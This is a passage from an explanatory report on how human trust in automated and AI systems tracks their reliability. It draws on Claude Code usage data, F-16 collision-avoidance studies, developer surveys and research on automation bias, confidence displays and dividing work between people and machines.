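The later study shows how much such factors can matter. In typical sessions, each instruction set off about 5 actions by the agent when Claude rated the user a novice at the task and 12 when it rated the user an expert, a difference of 140 percent. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only 9 percent, which compounds to about 41 percent over four steps. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from what experts were doing and when. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the program, but a similar adjustment might well shrink the rise in auto-approval too.

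Auto-approval may not require much trust, because developers can usually undo a change to their code. On the service through which other companies build on Anthropic's models, Claude judged only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions irreversible. If that is typical, people who auto-approve are not risking much. However, outside researchers at Stanford University found that over half of the Claude conversations they studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The two figures measure different things, since a conversation that ends in bad legal advice may not contain any irreversible actions.

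Anthropic is also studying its own product. It benefits if customers believe that experienced users trust the agent and still supervise it, and it uses this finding to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The Stanford study came from a pilot programme, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), in which three outside groups studied their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Their early results don't test the findings on auto-approval and interruption.

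This evidence shows fairly clearly that experienced users supervise the agent differently from new ones, but much less clearly that individual users came to trust it more.

### F-16 pilots and a system that takes the controls

Developers see the agent succeed or fail many times a day, but a fighter pilot may fly for years without seeing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, prevent a crash. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who have lost their bearings or passed out under high acceleration. The US Air Force brought it into service in September 2014, according to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015).

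Claude Code's users chose to try it, but many pilots did not want Auto-GCAS. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on air safety, says that engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983 and that pilots resisted it fiercely, even though it might save their lives. Their resistance mattered because pilots can switch the system off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS, then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes each. The system earned the pilots' trust mainly by not stepping in when it wasn't needed. To avoid unneeded interventions, its designers had asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The designers then had them rate their anxiety, to check that they hadn't pulled up sooner or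 later than they intended. This showed the designers the latest moment at which a pilot would normally act. Auto-GCAS could wait until after that moment, provided it still had time to clear the ground with the hardest pull-up the aircraft could manage.

The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft and not getting in the way of the mission. This order makes sense for trust because a pilot can see on every low flight whether the system interferes with her, but will almost never see whether it would save her. If it pulled up too early, she would stop trusting it and might have it switched off on the day she needed it.

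The test pilots had seen more than that, because they had tested the system thoroughly and watched it work. They also liked the two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as a pull-up approaches, and the manoeuvre itself, which they had learned in training. But fifteen test pilots' recollections cannot show how trust changed from month to month, and few squadron pilots get to try the system so thoroughly.

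The Air Force therefore planned a four-year study of pilots in ordinary service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews from the first year of field research. Pilots generally received the system well, and they came to trust it partly because it performed reliably and had saved lives. The ASASI slides list four confirmed saves, and Lachance mentions press reports of the first, over Syria, in February 2015. Few of the pilots can have been saved themselves, so for most of them the strongest evidence that the system works must have come from other people's flights.

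Pilots also tended to blame the system's faults on hardware. In the Beta model, a failure blamed on hardware would have a small value of f, because a bad sensor is weak evidence about whether the software's judgement is sound. This habit keeps failures unrelated to the software from reducing trust, but it could also lead pilots to excuse a real design flaw.

Ho and colleagues also report that the arrows on the display might change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues had already worried that pilots could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they dared to go. If trust in a safety system leads people to take more risks, its early record becomes a poor guide to its later performance, because that record dates from when people were still being cautious.

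The threshold at which people step in can also change. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, flown between 2021 and 2023, of an aircraft that can operate with or without a pilot. They argue that lists of factors that raise or lower trust are too static, because trust, the thresholds for it and people's behaviour all vary as those factors change during a test campaign.

### Six months of AI use on a German campus

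Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, collected both ratings of trust and a measure of use over time. Neither Anthropic's usage records nor the pilot interviews include both. The researchers surveyed students and academic staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months. Participants rated how reliable AI was, and how safe their data were with it, on scales from 1 to 8.

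| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 11 (52%) | 23 (64%) | 22 (96%) |
| Average rating of reliability | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Average rating of data safety | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Reliability ratings rose between the first two waves and then levelled off, but daily use kept rising until all but one participant used AI every day. Over the same six months, participants came to think their data were less safe. Someone can expect a program to give better answers and still expect the company behind it to be careless with what she types in. A single question about trust would not show this difference.

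The sample is too small, and changed too much between waves, to support firm conclusions. People joined and dropped out, so each wave's averages cover only those who answered that time. Students made up 43 percent of the first wave and 61 percent of the third. The researchers ran no statistical tests. Dropout may also have raised the figures for use, since people who had given up on AI had little reason to keep answering questionnaires about it.

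The survey also asked how people approached difficult problems. The share who thought about the problem, searched the internet, asked ChatGPT and then worked further on the result rose from 14 to 39 percent. Most people did not simply hand the problem to ChatGPT, but they still had trouble judging the answers. On the hardest of four mathematical test problems, about 82 percent of participants believed their solution was correct, while 47.8 percent of the answers were.

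### More use, less stated trust

The programming website Stack Overflow surveys developers every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more developers used AI tools in 2025 but fewer trusted them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the survey drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries between 29 May and 23 June 2025, and that 47.1 percent of respondents used AI tools daily. The figures for trust come from Jeffrey's *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less*, and the figures for distrust come from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

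| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 40% | 29% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

Some of the rise in use may come from a change in the survey question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2025 Stack Overflow stopped asking developers whether they used AI and began asking how often. Someone who tries an AI tool every few months might have answered "no" to the old question but would tick "infrequently" on the new one. Respondents also choose whether to take part, so trust would appear to fall if more developers who were annoyed with AI answered that year.

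Sceptical newcomers could explain at most part of the fall. Enthusiasts adopt a tool early, and later users may join because their colleagues or employers expect it, which would lower average trust among users without anyone changing their mind. Suppose Stack Overflow put the trust question only to people who use AI or plan to, a group that grew by 8 percentage points in 2025, and that none of the newcomers trusted AI. The share who trust it would then drop from 40 percent to about 36, still well above 29. If the survey asked everyone, the newcomers were already in the 2024 figure and can't explain any of the fall. Unless the two surveys reached quite different people, many developers must have lowered their opinion of AI.

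One reason developers go on using an AI tool they don't trust may be that they can check its drafts. Suppose a piece of code takes 30 minutes to write by hand. The AI produces a draft in 2 minutes, and the developer needs 8 more to test it. If the draft is wrong, she writes the code herself and has lost 10 minutes. If it is right, she has saved 20. The AI therefore saves her time on average if it is right more than a third of the time. A developer whose tool is right half the time has good reason both to use it every day and to tell Stack Overflow that she doesn't trust its accuracy.

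The result depends heavily on how long it takes to check the draft. If testing takes 20 minutes instead of 8, the AI has to be right at least 73 percent of the time to be worth using. Developers in the survey described code that looks plausible and compiles but doesn't work. Such code is worse than code that fails at once, because it takes longer to check. Developers are also probably a poor guide to other professions, since they can run a program to see whether it works, whereas a doctor has to examine the patients to check a triage ranking. Anthropic likewise expects trust to develop more slowly in medicine, law and finance, where checking an answer takes more effort.

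Experience can also lower trust while use grows. Someone who has heard that AI is brilliant and tries it twice may never see it fail, but a daily user will see many failures. If she started with inflated expectations, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have, her trust will fall even if the tool is useful to her. And if she gives it harder tasks as it improves, she may see it fail as often as before.

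Falling trust among developers in general may be compatible with rising auto-approval among experienced users of Claude Code. The survey closed almost three months before the first people in Anthropic's comparison signed up, and the agents may have improved enough in between to change some minds. The two sources also measure different things. Stack Overflow asked a broad range of developers whether they trusted the accuracy of AI in general. Anthropic recorded what people did with one program, on tasks they had chosen to give it, and the most experienced users were those who had kept coming back. A developer could distrust AI in general and still let this program edit her test files unsupervised, because she has watched it do so 200 times and can undo the result. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to follow the same developers for a year, record when they switch on auto-approval,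 and ask them each month how much they trust the program with that task.

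## How well does trust match reliability, and what improves the match?

A developer might let a coding agent edit her test files unsupervised, but not her company's payment system. If she chooses the wrong tasks to supervise, having about the right level of trust in the agent on average does little to help her.

### Why a correct average is not enough

Suppose the ward's triage program picks one of the twelve patients each night for the doctor to see first, and picks the right patient on 80 of 100 nights. The doctor follows 72 of the 80 right picks and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, or 84 in all. Because 84 is close to 80, a manager who compared the two totals would call her trust well calibrated.

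But when she rejects a right answer, she always sees the wrong patient first, so she gets all 8 of those nights wrong. When she rejects a wrong answer, she still has to find the right patient among the other eleven, which she does on 4 of the 8 nights. Together, the doctor and the program get 72 + 4 = 76 nights right, fewer than the program would have got alone.

The doctor's calibration is fine, but her resolution is poor. Resolution is her ability to tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones, and a simple measure of it is the gap between the share of right answers she follows (90 percent) and the share of wrong answers she follows (60 percent). The table compares her with two other doctors who also follow the program on 84 nights and correct half of the wrong answers they reject.

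| Resolution | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Nights right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 67 | 17 | 13 | 1.5 | 68.5 |
| The doctor in the example | 72 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 76 |
| Good | 78 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 85 |

A person improves on the machine only if she corrects more of its wrong answers than she loses of its right ones. Let r be the machine's reliability, F the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and S the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair beats the machine when

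$$\frac{F}{S} > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If a program is right 80 percent of the time, a doctor who overrules it improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers corrected is more than 4 times the share of right answers spoiled. The doctor corrects 20 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of the right ones, a ratio of only 2, so the changes lower accuracy. If the vendor improved the program to 99 percent, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so a doctor who kept overruling it out of habit would do more harm than before.

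The number of possible answers matters too. With only two patients on the ward, rejecting the wrong one would mean choosing the right one. The doctor would then correct all 8 wrong answers she rejected, and the pair would score 80, the same as the program.

### What makes trust rise and fall

Research on robots suggests that reliability affects trust, as it must for the two to match. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled results from studies published between 1996 and 2010. People's trust correlated at 0.34 with a robot's performance, which includes its reliability and false alarms. Trust correlated at only 0.03 with the robot's other attributes, such as its personality and how human it looked, and at 0.09 with characteristics of the person.

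Performance looks less dominant in the experiments from the same analysis. Better performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, but only two experiments tested this. Eight experiments on the robot's other attributes found an average effect of 0.47. The two experiments on human characteristics gave estimates of +0.01 and −0.88, which are weak evidence that differences between people don't affect trust. Nearly all the studies measured trust with a single rating after the interaction, and Hancock and colleagues excluded software that only gives advice, such as a triage program.

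Poor performance can discourage people from using a machine. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a combat robot that reached Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so their distrust may have matched its reliability.

Performance probably matters most when users are unsure how reliable a system will be. A later review, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, recommends improving robots' performance in those situations. This recommendation is tentative because only one of the review's two analyses of vulnerability gave a significant result.

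Recent work shows that people care which errors a machine makes as well as how many. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that detects people in images for driverless trains. They rated it lower when it missed someone who was easy to see or in danger. They also praised it for marking people too far away for the participants to see, although they could not tell such a detection from a false alarm. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it made an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task.

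People in these studies seem to judge the machine by what they can see and do themselves, so their trust tracks its reliability from case to case only if the machine does worse on the same cases they find hard.

### When people and AI do better together

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which a person works with an AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

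| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person is better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI is better than the person | −0.54 |

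People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the combinations, because researchers learn which is better only after the experiment, and taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the better performer's ability. A hospital that doesn't know whether its doctors or its program are better can't reliably choose the better one either. But this unfairness can hardly explain all of the −0.54 difference in experiments where the AI was better than people.

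The gain for creative tasks came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems. People who were better than the AI usually improved on its results, while less able people usually made them worse.

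One team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, had the same design and equally accurate AI systems in two different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone got 73 percent of the bird images right and people using it got 90 percent, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 images. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves instead of the AI. Part of the explanation may be simpler: correcting an error requires knowing the right answer, and people who score 55 percent on a question with two possible answers do barely better than chance.

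Under-trust causes losses too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists who received an AI's predictions did not improve on average, because they gave those predictions too little weight.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss returned in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means that the average person with AI outscored roughly 70 percent of those without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

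The 2026 estimate of the loss rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and a second AI from another company found no wrong averages or sample sizes in a further 30, but the team calls for larger independent audits. The estimate includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems tested have probably been superseded.

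As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and in the 2024 analysis people's interventions did the most damage when the AI was better than they were at the task. Hospitals may still have reason to keep the doctor, because the experiments scored only particular tasks and a doctor does more for patients than decide whom to see first. But a hospital that keeps her in charge of that decision because it expects her and the AI to decide better together than either would alone should check whether they do.

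### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the doctor first sees the patient wrongly ranked at the top, despite a nurse's warning. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when no alarm sounds and a nurse walks past a patient who is plainly struggling to breathe.

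People may not know how they would respond to an automated alert. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. If a hospital asked its nurses how they would respond to a doubtful alarm, their answers might be just as unreliable.

Over-trust is one cause of automation bias, and another is that accepting a machine's suggestion saves effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some did it deliberately, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others noticed only afterwards that they hadn't checked carefully. One participant said it "snapped me out of it" to find that an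 AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

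Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people who missed the defect had run generic checks that could not have revealed it, and some had seen evidence of it but misread it. A check improves resolution only if right and wrong answers give different results. If a nurse confirms that the triage ranking includes all twelve patients, she learns little about whether the order is right, because a wrong ranking can also include all twelve. She may catch an error if she compares the blood pressure that the program used with the one on the patient's monitor.

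### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

People get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, as well documented. A reliable machine rarely makes errors, so its supervisors are more likely to miss one when it occurs.

People miss rare targets even without a long shift. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled cases, and the share of cases that were targets ranged from small to large. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, when 10 percent of cases were targets, the average person missed more than half of them. When 90 percent were targets, the bias reversed, and people wrongly labelled more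 than half of the non-targets as targets.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. If three people each miss 40 percent of errors independently, a majority vote misses 35 percent, but if each misses 60 percent, the majority misses 65 percent. In the labelling experiments, too, adding judgements reduced misses in almost every condition; the exception was the one where individuals already missed more than half. Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that newly trained airport checkpoint screeners also miss rare targets.

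Some of these misses are reasonable given the odds. Suppose a triage ranking seems strange to the nurse in 80 percent of the cases where it is wrong and in 10 percent of the cases where it is right.

| Share of rankings that are wrong | Odd-looking and wrong, per 1,000 | Odd-looking but right, per 1,000 | Chance that an odd-looking ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

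The nurse is equally good at telling right rankings from wrong ones in both rows. When one ranking in five is wrong, her suspicions are usually correct, but when one in a hundred is wrong, she learns that they are nearly always mistaken and stops following them up. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before they speak up, and would describe this as a change only in the evidence she demands. But a nurse who no longer investigates odd rankings also stops learning what a wrong one looks like, so she probably becomes worse at spotting them eventually.

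The errors that remain in a good machine are also likely to be less obvious, since the vendor hears about the obvious ones and fixes them first.

This matters because many organisations rely on people to catch their AI's mistakes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues found that 74 percent of the 86 deployed agent systems they studied depended mainly on human evaluation.

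### Showing confidence

If a machine reports its confidence in each answer, a person could follow the high-confidence answers and check the others. This should improve resolution, provided that the answers with higher confidence are more often correct.

Suppose the triage program reports high confidence on 70 of the 100 nights and is right on 67 of them. On the other 30 nights it reports low confidence and is right on only 13. If the doctor always follows the program, she picks the right patient on 80 nights. Suppose instead she follows it only when its confidence is high and chooses by herself on the other 30 nights. If she is right on 18 of those, the total rises to 85. If she is right on only 10, it falls to 77. So even an accurate confidence score helps only if she can do better than the program on the cases it gets wrong most often, and she may well find those cases difficult too.

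In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explainable AI, summarizes controlled studies that offer one reason. The accuracy people observe often affects their trust and reliance more than the accuracy or confidence the system states. The paper also cites researchers who want interfaces to take account of how likely both the person and the AI are to be right. The doctor's 30 difficult nights show why that would help, although a hospital would first need a record of how she does on such nights without the program.

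### Explaining the machine's answers

The evidence on explanations seems contradictory. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from an AI that explained its answers (p = 0.002). According to earlier work summarised by Ventura and colleagues, explanations can raise trust without reliably improving decisions, and can make people confident in answers they should have questioned.

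These results can both be true, because the 2026 gain is measured against people working alone, and trusting the program indiscriminately is enough to produce such a gain. Suppose a doctor would be right on 60 nights without the program, and the program is right on 80. If its explanations persuaded her to follow it every time, she would be right on 20 more nights, but her resolution would be zero and the pair would do no better than the program alone. An explanation that reads well whether the answer is right or wrong could easily have this effect.

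Explanations therefore clearly change ratings and probably change decisions, but it is doubtful that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 2026 result is also exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

### Telling people about the machine's limitations

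Ventura and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI more accurately if someone first tells them where it goes wrong. They recruited 418 people in the UK, with no medical training required, and showed each person 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The best estimators could win a £1.50 bonus.

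Before the participants began, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. Other groups saw a confident prediction, an unconfident one, or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

The examples made little difference, whether favourable or unfavourable. The warning about distorted pictures had some effect. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' trust with six measures of the AI's performance. On three, people who received the warning differed significantly in calibration from those who saw no examples, but the researchers call these differences inconsistent. Any difference on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI disappeared once the researchers allowed for how trusting participants had been at the start.

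Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter much more than what they read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of pictures. The set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, and the introductory information added about 3 percent.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Participants who paid no attention and rated every prediction at 70 percent would look well calibrated if the AI was right on 70 percent of their pictures, and badly calibrated if it was right on 50 percent. The set of pictures would then account for differences in calibration even though participants had learned nothing from it. The raw trust ratings don't have this problem, and there the set accounted for only 6.4 percent of the variation and the introduction for another 5.4 percent.

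Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is unsurprising, because they never learned the true diagnoses and most could not have worked them out. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and their trust did end up close to reliability. A hospital that wants nurses to learn from experience with a triage program has to tell them what happened to the patients.

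The study offers weak evidence that disclosing an AI's limitations changes how people rate it. It doesn't show whether disclosure changes what people do, because participants only gave ratings and never had to accept or reject a prediction.

### Asking for the person's answer first

Most systems show their advice along with the problem. Instead, the doctor can write down which patient she would see first before she sees the program's choice. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. According to research summarised by Ventura and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance and can improve the combined result of person and AI, even when the AI also explains its advice. Few of the other remedies have been shown to change decisions as this one does.

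Choosing a patient before seeing the program's ranking also gives the doctor better evidence. If she has chosen the patient in bed 4 and the program picks bed 9, she knows they disagree and can look for the reason. Had she seen the ranking first, an error might have left her with only a faint sense that something was odd, which she has learned to ignore.

However, she has to do the whole task herself every time, which removes much of the reason for having the program. This may also make under-trust worse, because someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, and the radiologists in Agarwal's study already gave too much weight to their own view.

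Answering first does not keep several people's judgements independent if they all revise them after seeing the same advice. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, published a mathematical model of this in July 2026. Each member of a panel forms a view, sees the AI's answer, and then either copies it, with probability π, or keeps her own. If she is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, her final answer is right with probability

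$$\pi q + (1-\pi)p$$

This always lies between p and q. A person who copies at random has no resolution, so she can never outperform the better of the two.

Advice from an AI can make each member of a panel more accurate but the panel's majority less accurate. If five doctors each choose correctly between two diagnoses 70 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. If each doctor instead copies an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, but does so for only half the cases, each doctor's accuracy rises to 72.5 percent. The majority's accuracy falls to 79 percent, because when the AI is wrong, several doctors copy the same mistake. Karge and colleagues have not tested their model on real panels, and real doctors presumably copy more selectively. Still, a hospital that records doctors' answers before they see the AI's advice can compare them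 with the revised answers to find out whether the advice is helping.

### Practising on the machine's failures

Another approach is to show people the machine failing before they have to depend on it. Some training against automation bias has reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, though a programme for student pilots did reduce omissions. The unfavourable examples in the skin-lesion study had no distinct effect, but they were predictions the AI was unsure about, and participants only looked at them. People may learn more from having to find a fault than from seeing one.

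The research on rare targets suggests the more direct method of making errors more common. A hospital could plant wrong rankings among the real ones, reveal each planted ranking before anyone acts on it, and tell the nurses which they had missed. If this raised the share of wrong rankings from 1 percent to 10 percent, the chance that an odd-looking ranking was wrong would rise from 7 percent to 47 percent, and following up a suspicion would seem worthwhile again.

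Even that rate may not be enough, because people in the labelling experiment mentioned above still missed more than half of the targets at 10 percent. Planted errors also take up the nurses' time and increase their false alarms, and one that slipped through could harm a patient. They would teach resolution only if they resembled the program's real errors, and nobody has found those yet.

### Monitoring trust while people work

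A system could also try to measure trust continuously and step in when it departs from reliability. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype of this kind around a chatbot. It keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. H estimates the user's trust, mostly from whether she accepts the chatbot's answers and partly from her ratings. M estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness. The program subtracts one from the other:

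$$\Delta = H - M$$

If the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the program classifies the user as over-trusting or under-trusting. It then displays a warning and may also instruct the chatbot to respond differently.

Fifteen people used the prototype for legal, financial or hiring tasks, in 144 logged steps. Without their knowledge, an observer sometimes planted faults in the chatbot's answers or prompted it to correct them. The observer recorded each of these events, and M changed with each one. In one legal session, M fell to 0.73 after the first fault, while the participant's trust rose to 0.88. A second fault lowered M to 0.49, leaving a gap of 0.38 between M and her trust. At the next step, after she had seen the faulty answer, her trust fell to 0.65.

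Participants' trust scores did not change after 16 of the 25 faults. They also stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps where the program classified someone as over-trusting and displayed only a warning to check the output.

Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all 6 cases of over-trust, a much better result, but this is no evidence that the participants' judgement improved. The program counts a correction as evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy, so M rises whatever the participant thinks. In 3 of the 6 cases the participant's trust rose too, and the gap narrowed only because M rose by more. In at least 2 of the others her trust fell, perhaps because the correction revealed a flaw she hadn't noticed. A corrected answer is still useful, but Ding and colleagues do not claim that the narrower gap shows better judgement. They designed the study to find faults in the prototype,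 with no comparison group that could show cause and effect.

One fault they found would be dangerous in a hospital. M started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general knowledge test, so the program classified every user as under-trusting before she had asked a question. Under-trusting users got a message that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it. The program could therefore encourage a lawyer to trust the chatbot before there was any evidence that it could do her task.

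A single gap also doesn't measure resolution. The doctor in the worked example would have a gap of 0.04 (0.84 minus 0.80), below every threshold Ding and colleagues used. The monitor would therefore classify her as well calibrated, even though she and the program together did worse than the program alone. Ding and colleagues recommend that a later version compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores, which might reveal such cases.

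### Dividing the work

These remedies are all meant to make people better at judging a machine's answers one by one. An institution can avoid some of that judging by giving the person and the machine different parts of the task. On the ward, the nurse could take the measurements, the program could rank the patients, and the doctor could decide only what treatment each patient needs.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that had assigned separate subtasks in advance. The average result was slightly better than either party alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. By 2026 there was more evidence, and experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and compared better with the stronger party alone (p = 0.031). These results measure task performance rather than ratings, which makes them more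 useful than most findings on trust. However, the experiments were not randomly assigned to either arrangement, and tasks that divide neatly may also be easier to do well together.

Where people must check a machine's answers, an institution can reduce how many they check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. One likely reason is that the second system's errors were easier to single out for review. A hospital that compared the two on accuracy would see almost no difference, but its nurses would have about a third more checking to do with the first.

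## Does one unreliable machine lower trust in the others?

A nurse on a hospital ward depends on twelve monitors and a triage program. If the monitor at bed 4 gives false alarms every night, she will expect little of it. She may also expect less of the other eleven monitors, or even of the triage program, though none of them has given her any trouble. The hospital could then lose much of the benefit of the good machines because of one bad one.

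### Two hypotheses

With component-specific trust, a person judges each machine on its own record, so false alarms from the monitor at bed 4 affect only her trust in that monitor. With system-wide trust, she judges the machines as one unit, so a failure in one lowers her trust in all of them. Researchers call this loss of trust in the reliable machines the pull-down effect, or contagion.

People could also do some of both. One simple way to describe this is to let a person's trust in machine i depend partly on its own reliability, R<sub>i</sub>, and partly on the average reliability of the whole group:

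$$\text{trust}_i = (1-w)R_i + w\bar{R}$$

Trust is component-specific if w is 0 and fully system-wide if w is 1. Suppose a person uses four machines. Three are always right, and one is right 60 percent of the time.

| w | Trust in each reliable machine | Trust in the faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 75% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

System-wide trust makes the person under-trust the three good machines and over-trust the bad one. Her average trust matches the machines' average reliability in every row, so only the resolution of her trust gets worse.

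Averaging also means that one bad machine matters less in a larger group. If one machine in eight is right 70 percent of the time and the rest are always right, the average is about 96 percent, so trust in each good machine falls by only about 4 points. Trust in every machine would fall to 70 percent only if people judged the whole group by its worst member.

### Experiments with gauges and drones

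The earliest evidence was for component-specific trust. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, the faulty pump lowered trust in itself but not in the equipment that still worked.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. Their 36 participants watched two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability, rather than evaluating each aid separately.

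Two aids may be too few to generalise from, so *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70 or 100 percent of the time. Participants performed better when given information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

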